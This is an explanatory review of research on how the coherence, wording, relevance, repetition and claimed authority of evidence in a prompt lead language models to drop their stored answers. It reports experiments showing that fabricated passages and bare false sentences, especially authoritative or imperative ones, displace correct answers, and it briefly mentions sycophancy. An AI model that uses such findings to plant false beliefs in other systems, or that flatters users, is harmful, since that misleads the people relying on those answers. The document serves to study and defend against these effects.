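# How coherence, repetition, ordering and claimed authority of evidence sway language models

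## Stored beliefs, supplied evidence and how a change of answer is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. After training on enough text about France, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model holds this fact in its parameters, which is why many papers speak of parametric memory or parametric knowledge. A plainer term is stored belief, meaning the answer a model gives when its prompt, the text it has to continue, contains a question but no evidence. "Belief" here means a pattern of answering. A stored belief can be false, and a model has no stored belief on many questions.

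The prompt also shapes the answer, because the model computes its next-word probabilities from everything in it. Adding a sentence to the prompt can therefore change the answer without changing the parameters. Research on knowledge conflicts studies what happens when the added text contradicts the stored belief, and which features of that text make the model abandon its answer: whether the text is coherent, how often the claim is repeated, where it appears in the prompt, and whose authority it invokes.

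Supplied evidence can reach a model by several routes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program compares the user's question with a collection of documents and picks out a few passages, which the system adds to the prompt before the model answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) explain in *Whose Facts Win?* that developers do this because models that rely only on their stored beliefs often fabricate facts. When a model calls a tool, such as a database or a booking system, the system adds the tool's output to the prompt in the same way. The user may also assert something. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, distinguish this last route from retrieval, since a user may state an assumption that the model ought to adopt for the sake of the question, whereas retrieved text may be noisy.

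Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which day a certain museum closes. The guidebooks in the training text listed Tuesday, and without other evidence the model answers Tuesday. Now suppose the assistant searches first, and a page listing Monday is added to the prompt. The page is counter-evidence, and if the model now answers Monday, it has flipped. The new answer may be right, since the museum could have changed its hours after training ended. But the page could also be out of date, concern another museum of the same name, or be a forgery. A flip is any such change of answer, whether or not the new answer is better and whether or not anything stored in the model has changed.

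### Establishing that a belief is stored

To measure a departure from a stored belief, researchers must first find out what the belief is. They usually do this by closed-book questioning, in which the model answers without being given any evidence to consult. According to *DisentQA* (2022), forerunners of this method include the fill-in-the-blank sentences that Petroni and colleagues used in 2019 to extract facts from language models.

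Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built the most fully described version. They asked a model a question, such as who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and had it give both an answer (Demis Hassabis) and a supporting background paragraph. They discarded replies of "unknown", since these show no stored answer, but kept wrong answers, because those are also stored in the parameters. They kept a question only if a separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, confirmed that the paragraph supported the answer. They then asked the question again with the paragraph as the only evidence in the prompt, and dropped the question if the answer changed.

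The GPT-4 question set started with 14,267 questions from PopQA, a collection about people, places and works. Of these, 73 were dropped because the model abstained or gave a malformed reply, 2,418 in the check on whether the model's own paragraphs supported its answers, and 339 when the question was repeated. Another 1,893 were dropped because the counter-evidence written for them did not clearly support the answer it was meant to support, which left 9,544.

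Repeating the question is a fairly gentle test of stability, because the model answers while seeing a paragraph that supports its first answer. A belief that would change if the question were reworded can still pass. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested for this in *Task Matters*. They took questions with two rival answers, asked the model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and counted a belief as stored only if the model accepted the same answer every time and rejected the other. They required the rejection because yes-or-no questions encourage sycophancy, that is, agreement with whatever the questioner seems to assert, so a single "yes" is weak evidence of a belief. They treat the surviving set as a cautious lower bound. The filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and 177 for the small open model OLMo2-7B, so a comparison between models in such a study is partly a comparison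 between different sets of questions.

Earlier practice was less strict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which formalised the problem of knowledge conflict, kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original, true passage in the prompt, so a model could qualify by copying the answer from the passage. *ConflictBank* (2024) rules this out by requiring a correct answer both with and without evidence.

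All these procedures sort beliefs into stored and not stored. Probabilities give a finer measure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model takes an entity to be real by wording the question in several ways and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. It measures the belief as the probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

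### Three test set-ups

Most experiments on this subject use one of three designs, and applying a result from one design to another requires justification.

In the one-passage test, the prompt contains one passage that contradicts the model's stored answer and no passage that supports it. In our example, the stored answer is Tuesday and the passage's answer is Monday. Xie and colleagues ran this test with passages written by another model and with passages made by entity substitution, which replaces the answer's name in a true passage with another name. The test is a simple way to find out whether a given kind of evidence can displace a stored answer at all. It also resembles a system whose tool returns one document.

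The opposed-passages test adds a passage that agrees with the stored belief, so the prompt holds one passage for Monday and one for Tuesday. Xie and colleagues use the model's own background paragraph from the closed-book stage as the agreeing passage. A model that now answers Tuesday may be drawing on its parameters, on the agreeing passage or on both, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. The order of the passages can also affect the answer, so researchers shuffle it or run every question in both orders.

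In the invented-entity test, two passages disagree about something made up for the experiment. Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting descriptions. They presented each pair as two plain tables, so that style could not favour either side, and showed it in both orders. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses a smaller invented world, in which a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet and two sources report on its location. Because the model has no stored belief about these invented facts, the tests can only measure which passage it chooses. With position balanced out, a steady preference must come from some feature of the passages.

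The invented-entity test works only if the entities are unknown to the model. For a related purpose, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checks made-up names by searching the web for each one and then testing the model itself, excluding any name the model rates as more likely real than not. The invented-entity test shows which of two passages a model prefers, but not whether that preference could overcome something the model learned in training. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) accordingly treats passages on matters where a model has no prior belief as a separate case, with no conflict to resolve.

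*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out a common classification that distinguishes conflicts between prompt and memory, conflicts among passages in the prompt, and conflicts within memory. The one-passage test isolates the conflict between prompt and memory, and the invented-entity test isolates the conflict among passages. The opposed-passages test contains both. The stability checks are meant to screen out conflict within memory beforehand, by detecting when a model gives different answers to rephrasings of the same question.

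### Measures

A free-form reply can mention both answers ("usually Tuesday, though this page has Monday"), which makes it hard to count as either. Many researchers therefore have the model choose from fixed options. Xie and colleagues offered the stored answer, the counter-answer and "uncertain".

In an invented data set, a model has a stored belief on each of 100 questions. Answering closed-book, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Researchers then show it one passage per question that contradicts its answer. The passage is false for the 80 questions the model got right and happens to be true for the 20 it got wrong.

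| Closed-book answer | Keeps stored answer | Gives counter-answer | "Uncertain" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 27 | 45 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

The memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues defined and much later work has adopted, is the share of stored answers among the replies that take one side or the other:

memorization ratio = stored / (stored + counter) = 30 / (30 + 60) = 33%

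A high ratio means that the model mostly keeps its stored answers, and a low ratio means that it mostly follows the passage. The ratio leaves out the ten uncertain replies. This does no harm when such replies are few, but a model with 3 stored answers, 6 counter-answers and 91 refusals to choose would also score 33%, although it behaves quite differently. For this reason, *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports a separate ratio of "unknown" replies. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) object in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the ratio, as researchers ordinarily use it, gives one figure for a whole model and none for a particular passage or topic, and that it applies only when the passage contradicts what the model believes.

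The flip rate takes the questions that the model first answered correctly and gives the share on which it moves to the counter-answer:

flip rate = counter-answers / questions first answered correctly = 45 / 80 = 56%

Every flip in this group is a change from right to wrong, so the 56% figure measures harm. Including the other 20 questions would mix in corrections, because the model first answered those wrongly. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a stubborn rate, the share of initially correct answers that survive contrary evidence, which here is 27 / 80, or 34%. The remaining 66% is larger than the 56% that flipped because it includes the eight replies of "uncertain", a difference that readers need to allow for when comparing papers. For initially wrong answers, the paper uses a persuasion rate, the share that correct evidence puts right, which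 here is 15 / 20, or 75%.

Measuring the shift in answer probability reveals changes too small to make one answer overtake another, which counts miss. Suppose the model, without evidence, answers the museum question with "Tuesday" at a probability of 0.72 and "Monday" at 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the two rival answers to sum to 1, which makes Monday 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. With the page in the prompt, the raw probabilities are 0.49 for Tuesday and 0.21 for Monday, so Monday's rescaled probability rises to 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30.

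shift = P(counter-answer with evidence) − P(counter-answer without evidence) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

The model still answers Tuesday, so neither the memorization ratio nor the flip rate changes. For the whole data set, suppose the counter-answer starts at 0.10 on every question and ends at 0.90 on the 60 questions where the model adopted it, 0.30 on the 30 where it did not, and 0.50 on the 10 uncertain ones. The average shift is (60 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.58.

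The invented-entity test needs a different baseline because a question about a fictional person has no sensible answer without evidence. Schuster and colleagues first show the model the two rival tables without sources and record the probability of option A. They then attach a source to each table and subtract the old probability from the new, which removes any preference the model already had for that option. For example, if the probability of "upper cabinet" rises from 0.55 to 0.70 when they attribute its table to one source and the rival table to another, the effect of that pair of sources is 0.15 in favour of "upper cabinet".

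Du and colleagues generalise the idea from two answers to all of them. Their persuasion score for a passage (not to be confused with the persuasion rate of Zhao and colleagues) compares the entire distribution of answers before and after:

persuasion score = sum over all answers a of p(a | passage, question) × log [ p(a | passage, question) / p(a | question) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the passage changes nothing. If only the two museum answers counted, moving Monday from 0.10 to 0.30 would score 0.15, and moving it from 0.10 to 0.90 would score 1.76, in units called nats. The score is also positive when a passage makes the model more confident in Tuesday, so the researcher has to check separately which answer became more likely.

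### What the task asks for

These figures can't be read as error rates until the correct answer is specified, and that depends on how the task is worded. Sun and colleagues give the example of Kodimunai. One model's stored belief is that most people there live from fishing, but the passage in the prompt lists information technology, medicine, engineering and trade. The correct answer is the passage's list if the model is told to answer strictly from the context, fishing if it is told to ignore the context and answer from its own belief, and both if it is told to combine the two while bearing in mind that the source may be unreliable. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) makes the same point with the opening phrases "Based on this document" and "Based on your own knowledge", which turn one conflict into two tasks with opposite correct answers.

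In the invented data set, then, the 30 stored answers are mistakes if the task was to report what the documents contain, and the 60 counter-answers are mistakes if the task was to ignore them. The instruction "answer the question" leaves the task unspecified, and designers differ in how they define it. Zhou and colleagues hold that retrieved text should generally override stored knowledge, since otherwise there would be little point in retrieving it. Under one prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), the model must look out for contradictions among the documents and choose the most reliable answer, which takes judgement as well as the reading required by the documents-only instruction.

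The wording of prompts can also differ slightly between the conditions of a single study. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer "according to the given information" and added "and your knowledge" in only some evidence conditions. Part of any difference in results between conditions with and without the added words could therefore come from the instruction rather than the evidence.

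## Coherent, detailed passages compared with bare assertions

A well-written passage differs from a bare assertion in its coherence (how well its statements fit one another and its main claim), detail (how much specific information it contains), relevance (how directly it bears on the question) and assertiveness (how much certainty its wording expresses). Suppose again that a model has a stored belief that a museum closes on Tuesdays, and the user asks which day it closes. In the table below, each passage after the first changes one of these features and keeps the claim.

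| Feature changed | Passage |
| --- | --- |
| None | The city museum closes on Mondays. Visitors can come on any other day. |
| Less coherence | The city museum closes on Mondays. Visitors can come on any day but Tuesday. |
| More detail | The city museum closes on Mondays. Visitors can come on any other day from ten until six, by the Mill Street entrance. |
| More relevance | This page is about which day the city museum closes. The city museum closes on Mondays. Visitors can come on any other day. |
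| More assertiveness | The city museum definitely closes on Mondays. Visitors can certainly come on any other day. |

The less coherent passage gives a reason to doubt its claim, because its second sentence fits the old answer. The other changes add no evidence, since neither opening hours nor a line announcing the topic bears on whether the museum closes on Mondays. If a model answers "Monday" more often after such a change, it is responding to something other than the strength of the evidence.

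In real text these four features tend to increase together. A writer who adds detail also makes the passage longer and often repeats words from the question, which raises its relevance. Plausibility is separate from all four because it depends on how well the claim fits what the model learned in training. A coherent page could still be implausible, for example if it gave the closing day as 30 February.

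### Swapped names and written passages

Early experiments often used incoherent passages, though none set out to study coherence. Longpre and colleagues tested whether question-answering systems read the documents they retrieve. They trained T5, a text-generating model, on questions paired with one retrieved document each. They then took questions the model had answered correctly from the right document and replaced the answer in that document with another name, a method called entity substitution. One document states that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. When "Germany" is changed to "Taiwan", the model still answers Germany.

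The results depended heavily on the training questions. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions written by people, rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and it gave the old name in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles, gave the old name in up to 75% of cases. Many of the remaining replies contained neither the name the model had correctly given before the swap nor the one in the altered text.

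The swapped passages mostly read smoothly. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. They judged the new name a grammatical fit in 84% of passages when it came from the same data set and was of the same type (a person for a person, a place for a place), compared with 98% for untouched passages. When they deliberately chose a name of the wrong type, such as the United Nations in place of Saint Peter at the gates of heaven, the figure fell to 16%. But this kind of fluency is only grammatical. The sentence about war with Taiwan is fluent even though everything else in it still fits Germany.

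Incoherence can't fully explain the old answers, however. The same procedure produced both sets of altered passages, yet the model returned to the old answers most often on questions it had seen in training, and less often on questions whose answers never appeared there. Its confidence followed a similar pattern. When the model adopted the new name, it was less confident than it had been with the original document in 70% of cases for training questions, 61% for NewsQA questions, which came from a different domain, and 52% for questions whose answers were absent from training. A swap seems to affect the model more when the passage contradicts something it has learned.

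Longpre and colleagues also added passages with swapped answers to the training material. Reliance on memory then dropped to negligible levels, and scores on questions from an unfamiliar source rose by 4 to 7%. The passages were no more coherent than before, but the model had learned to answer from the document, and leftover clues no longer led it to the memorized answer.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues argued that name-swapping had made contrary evidence too easy to dismiss. In their example, they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a statement about the American capital, producing the claim that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. When they asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The country and the monument, whose name includes "Washington", both point to the old answer.

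Xie and colleagues instead had a model write the contrary passage from scratch. They elicited the stored answer with closed-book questions, picked a counter-answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean in place of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. For StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, they reversed the stored answer. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer (entailment). The researchers read 200 of its judgements and found 99% of them correct. Finally, a consistency check dropped questions on which the tested model abandoned its stored answer even when shown its own paragraph.

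ChatGPT wrote the contrary passages for all eight models in the study. In a pilot with 1,000 examples, models were equally receptive to passages by ChatGPT and by GPT-4, and ChatGPT was cheaper.

Xie and colleagues used this material to run both methods on the same models, with questions from PopQA. Models that read a swapped passage tended to keep their stored answers, even though the instruction clearly told them to use the evidence. This tendency was strongest in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. When the same models read a written passage, they mostly gave the counter-answer. The researchers inspected 50 of the exceptions and found that most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not contradict the stored answer directly enough.

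In a related condition, with two written passages for the counter-answer and none for the stored one, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM2. On StrategyQA, the range was much wider, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-7B was thus the least resistant of the eight models on questions about people, places and works, but the most resistant when the answer depended on reasoning. Written passages have a strong effect on simple factual questions, but we can't assume the effect is as strong elsewhere.

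### Whether coherence did the work

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. Their design rules out some other explanations. The swapped passages were edited versions of paragraphs that models had written, so both kinds of passage had a machine-written style. Both methods also replaced the answer with a name of the same type, so one set of claims was probably not much more far-fetched than the other.

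Other differences remain, as one of the printed examples shows. Asked about the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model answered Paris and wrote a 56-word paragraph explaining that the city was chosen for its central location and strategic importance. Compared with an edited version of that paragraph, the counter-passage written for the Mauritanian town of Néma is a little longer, at 67 words, and more explicit. It calls Néma the capital three times and appeals to an authority by saying that the French government's official website lists it as such.

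The same example shows that a swap can leave a passage coherent. With "Néma" in place of "Paris", the first paragraph would describe Néma's central location and its long history as a royal centre, and a reader who knew nothing of France would find nothing wrong with it. Since some swaps are more obvious than others, a researcher could sort the passages by how many leftover clues they contain and check whether the number of retained answers rises with the number of clues. This would test coherence more directly than comparing two ways of producing text.

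There is also some doubt about what incoherence does to the model. One possibility is that the model detects that a passage doesn't hang together and gives it less weight. The other is that leftover clues simply make the old answer more probable, as any mention of the Washington Monument would. Three variants of the example could separate these explanations:

| Evidence | Coherent? | Clue to the old answer? |
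| --- | --- | --- |
| London, the USA's capital, has a large monument. | Yes | Only "USA" |
| London, the USA's capital, has the Washington Monument. | No | Yes |
| London, the USA's capital, has the Great Pyramid. | No | Only "USA" |

If a model answers Washington only when the passage mentions the Washington Monument, association is enough to explain the answer. If it also answers Washington when the passage mentions the Great Pyramid, it is probably discounting text that makes no sense. The comparison by Xie and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the details that made their swapped passages incoherent were also clues to the stored answer.

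### A gap of 49 points

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, turns the contrast between these two studies into a general theory. According to the paper, experiments on knowledge conflict have mixed up three situations. When the model is given a single contradicting document, the outcome depends on the document's quality, above all its coherence. When the model's own answer is also explicitly under consideration, the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the fact. When the instruction specifies a source, the instruction determines the outcome.

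The case for coherence rests on a gap of 49 percentage points, which the paper calculates by subtracting a rate of ignoring documents from a rate of following them. It reports that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time, while those of Xie and colleagues updated their answers about 96% of the time. A model that ignores the document 47% of the time follows it at most 53% of the time, so the gap in following is 43 points if every reply took one side or the other, and wider if some replies gave neither answer. Such replies were common in the T5 experiments, so the true difference could well be larger than the paper claims.

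Neither figure summarizes its study well, either. T5 gave the old answer in at most 20% of cases with some combinations of training and test sets, and in as many as 75% with others. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA with two written passages, where a memorization ratio of 3.7% leaves 96.3% for the counter-answer. PaLM2's result would have given 84%. The two studies also used different models, questions and instructions. Xie and colleagues' comparison within their own study, where the same models read both kinds of passage, is much better evidence that the kind of passage matters.

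Jeripity Venkata's own experiment is relevant to coherence in a way the theory doesn't anticipate. He took 450 questions from PopQA and wrote one sentence for each, stating a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. He gave no reasons, detail or surrounding text. Five models answered the questions under several conditions, three of which appear below. He used a subset of 100 questions to test the instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge.

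| Model | Wrong answer adopted: sentence alone | After the model had stated its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A bare assertion displaced the answer about as often as the written passages of Xie and colleagues had. Part of the reason is that the study did not first select questions on which the models had firm beliefs. Without any document, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly. But even for the best-known third of the subjects, every model except Llama adopted the wrong answer at least 94% of the time.

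These results suggest a narrower reading of the earlier ones. A single sentence has no room for the leftover clues that Xie and colleagues found in swapped passages, and it also lacks the detail of their written passages. Since single sentences were accepted 98% of the time, clues to the old answer probably explain much of the resistance to swapped passages, and persuasive detail is not needed to overcome a stored answer on questions of this sort. Acceptance this high leaves almost no room for improvement, so the experiment cannot establish whether detail would help where a bare assertion fails.

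Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he did not vary coherence and proposes testing fluent and swapped passages on the same questions. Xie and colleagues had in effect already run this test. The comparison still lacks a bare assertion, tested with the same questions, models and instruction as the two kinds of passage.

The other columns of the table show why comparing studies with different prompts is risky. In the second condition, the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the sentence appeared, introduced by the words "New source disagrees". Acceptance fell in all five models. It fell by 43 points for DeepSeek, though a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in this condition supported neither answer. In the third condition, the prompt contained an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then adopted the wrong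 answer in 6% of cases, whereas all five models adopted it in every case when the instruction was to use only the document. The sentence was the same each time, so an instruction can change the result by far more than the disputed 49 points, at least in models that follow it well.

### Relevance, style and real documents

Relevance may explain some of the effect that researchers attribute to coherence. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined this with ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with real web pages supporting opposite answers. A page's win rate is how often the model's answer agrees with that page when it is shown alongside one supporting the opposite answer. The study looked for page features that correlated with win rate, and also edited pages to see what changed.

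Measures of relevance to the question mattered considerably more than style. Adding one line at the top of a page to announce that the text was about the question raised the page's win rate substantially, even though the line contained no evidence. Features that people might see as signs of reliability, including informational content, scientific references and a confident tone, mostly made no difference or lowered the win rate.

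This result can be reconciled with the success of detailed passages in the work of Xie and colleagues, because the settings differed. ConflictingQA paired each web page with a competing one, whereas the written passages appeared in the prompt without competing evidence. The written passages were also highly relevant, since ChatGPT composed each one to support a specific answer to a specific question. They may have succeeded because they stated the answer plainly, and the detail may have contributed little.

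*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) provides some support for the idea that machine-written text is more relevant to a question than retrieved text, even when the two are equally long. The study compared model-generated passages with passages retrieved by a search, matched in length at a little over 100 words. One of its measures was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. For questions from Natural Questions, with Llama2-13b as the generator, the average similarity between passage and question was 0.12 for retrieved passages and 0.19 for generated ones. On a second set of questions, the averages were 0.18 and 0.32.

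The same study separated length from completeness. Cutting a retrieved document to a fixed number of words can break off a sentence or an argument in the middle. The researchers therefore shortened some generated passages at the end of a sentence, even where this left the content unfinished, and had others written to the right length from the start. Because the two versions had similar length and similar overlap with the question, comparing them can test whether a model prefers a complete passage. Completeness is one part of what people mean by a well-written text.

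A passage can also sway a model by mentioning a suitable name. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered some retrieved passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the change in meaning and still answered with the name in the passage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models weigh how well a passage's statements fit together. It is also a reason for caution about Xie and colleagues' entailment check, which guarantees that a passage supports its answer but doesn't show that this support swayed the model.

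Even irrelevant passages can lead a model to abandon its stored answer. Xie and colleagues took questions on which their models had passed the stability checks and added a passage that a search had ranked highly but that did not concern the person or thing in the question. With one such passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer in only 9.8% of cases, chose "uncertain" in 72.0%, and chose an answer drawn from the irrelevant passage in 18.2%. Llama2-7B chose the irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases.

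ChatGPT's uncertainty is arguably the right response to an instruction to answer from the evidence, but Llama2-7B's choices are plainly errors. Both models did much better when the prompt also contained a passage for each side. ChatGPT then gave an irrelevant answer in under 1% of cases. Llama2-7B did so in 2.6% of cases, and in 13.1% when the prompt had three irrelevant passages. A changed answer in the one-passage test can therefore reflect the presence of a document as well as its qualities, so a fair estimate of coherence's effect would subtract the effect of an irrelevant passage.

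A model can reject a claim because it is implausible, even if it finds no fault with the text's coherence. *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (2025) controls for plausibility with three kinds of evidence: text that agrees with the model's knowledge, text that contradicts it plausibly, and text that contradicts it implausibly. Without this kind of control, random substitution can produce absurd claims. Jeripity Venkata read through 60 cases in which Llama had resisted a one-line assertion. Most concerned facts that the model knew well, but a few of the claims were impossible. One sentence made an Assyrian king of around 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another named a man who had died in 1954 as director of *Breaking Bad*, which was first broadcast in 2008.

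It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ordinary documents. Jeripity Venkata cites two earlier results on assertive wording. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found in controlled experiments that it made models follow the supplied text more often, but Hagström and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation between it and models' use of real documents. Researchers can change the wording in an experiment and keep everything else constant, but retrieved web pages also differ in topic, length and relevance, which may outweigh any effect of a confident tone.

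### How the wording of a bare assertion matters

The most thorough study of whether a sentence's wording affects its power to displace a model's stored answer is *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, by Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026). They took facts from PopQA, paired each with a false alternative, and expressed the false claim in 19 ways. Seven vary the form of the sentence, for example by turning it into a question or a command. Three vary where the information is said to come from (evidentiality), two vary how certain the speaker sounds (epistemic stance), and seven vary the tone, from formal to sarcastic.

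The version in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) uses 3,458 facts, which yield 65,702 sentences. A preprint uses 3,462 facts and 65,778 sentences, made from ten templates for each way of speaking. Both versions report tests of 18 models from three families, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

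After each sentence, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions. For the claim that the capital of France is London, a model counted as following the sentence only if it denied that Paris is the capital and affirmed that London is. It counted as keeping its stored answer only if it gave the reverse replies. The researchers excluded all other combinations, along with any fact that the model could not confirm in both directions beforehand. The context-following rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the model followed the sentence.

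This rate is 1 minus the memorization ratio, so it has the same limitation. Even the best models passed the filter on prior knowledge for fewer than half of the sentences in the preprint version, and one small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, passed it for only 383. The researchers excluded that model and the Gemma base model with 1 billion parameters, which left 16 models for analysis.

To find out which wordings were consistently persuasive, the researchers ranked the 19 types of wording within each model, averaged each type's ranks across models, and compared the averages with what random shuffling would produce. In the preprint version, ten types differed from chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

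| Wording | Example with a false claim | Rank against chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child-directed | Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London. | Higher |
| Imperative | Remember that London is the capital of France. | Higher |
| Formal | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | Higher |
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | Higher |
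| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | Higher |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France! | Higher |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. | Lower |
| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Lower |
| Weak stance | The capital of France might be London. | Lower |
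| Interrogative | Isn't London the capital of France? | Lower |

The results section of the ACL version has a shorter list, in which imperative, emotional and authority wordings are above chance and weak stance is below it. These four findings are the safest because they appear in both lists. The test compares ranks, so a wording can stand out by being slightly more persuasive in almost every model. It doesn't measure how many answers the wording changed.

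The wording that expresses strong certainty ("The capital of France is definitely London") is on neither list. Hedging a claim made models less likely to follow it, but expressing strong certainty did not reliably make them more likely to follow it than the other wordings did. A plain statement already presents its content as true, so "definitely" may add little. This fits the findings from web pages, where a confident tone brought no advantage.

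Some of the differences have more to do with meaning than with persuasion. "Suppose London is the capital of France" asks the listener to reason within a made-up situation, so a model that then answers "London" has understood the request. "Remember that" is an instruction. The counterfactual claims only what would be the case if something else were false, and "My brother believes" commits the speaker to nothing about France. A competent reader would treat all these sentences differently from a flat assertion, and a model that does the same has shown good comprehension. The study's results can't be used to distinguish such comprehension from gullibility, because the follow-up questions don't specify whether the model should answer within the supposition or about the real world.

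Recognising that someone believes a claim is different from adopting it. A model should be able to accept that the brother believes the answer is London while itself answering Paris. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tests this recognition in 9 models, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. Earlier work had found that capable models often fail to acknowledge a user's false belief. In this study, the weakness is much smaller or absent under some phrasings, so testing only one phrasing would have been misleading.

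The models also differed greatly. Base models were generally at least as likely as instruction-tuned ones to follow the false sentence. Du, Kümpel and colleagues suggest in the preprint that instruction tuning rewards attention to what is in the prompt, but that would be expected to make tuned models follow the false sentence more often. Their suggestion better fits the exception, Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed the false sentences 18.1% more than its base version in the preprint, or 10.6% more in the ACL version.

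In the Gemma and Llama families, larger models followed the false sentence less, but the tuned Qwen3 models followed it at a high rate at every size. Longpre and colleagues had likewise found that reliance on memory grew with the size of T5, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern on swapped passages when they compared Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B with their 7-billion-parameter relatives, and suggested that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. But a one-line claim that London is the capital of France has no surrounding details, such as a monument in the wrong city, to make it incoherent. If larger models resist that claim too, their resistance to swapped passages may come at least partly from firmer stored beliefs. Du, Kümpel and colleagues favour the same explanation for their own result.

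## Repetition and independent confirmation

Most of the passages compared so far appeared only once. A search usually returns several documents, and some may make the same claim. In the museum example, the model's stored answer is Tuesday and one page in its prompt gives Monday. Additional passages giving Monday can have quite different origins.

| What appears in addition | Example | New evidence? |
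| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim repetition | A second site reprints the page word for word. | No |
| Paraphrase | A travel blog rewords the page without checking it. | No |
| Majority of documents | Three of the four pages in the prompt give Monday. | Depends on where each page got its information |
| Independent confirmation | A visitor reports finding the doors locked on a Monday. | Yes |

Counting the sources that support a claim doesn't show whether they are independent. Three pages that give Monday as the answer could be based on three separate visits or on one press release, and the prompt may look much the same either way. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) adds the case of collusion, where separate outlets agree on a false claim without copying one another and so appear to be independent sources.

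Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019, and it linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They treat this as a lower bound because the sample left out the matching copies of many articles. Of 150 linked pairs they labelled with an AI assistant's help, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

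### What a further report should be worth

When the strength and origin of a report are known, probability theory determines how much the report should change a belief. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a museum closes on Tuesdays rather than Mondays, a probability of 90%. Suppose also that a report of Monday closing is three times as likely to appear if the museum closes on Mondays as if it closes on Tuesdays. Each independent report of Monday closing then divides the odds for Tuesday by three. A copy of an earlier report does not change the odds, because it would have appeared whether or not the original was right.

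| Evidence for Monday | Odds, Tuesday to Monday | Probability of Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One report and two copies of it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three reports that partly share a source | about 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Three independent reports | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Three independent reports should therefore make the model flip, and one report with two copies should not.

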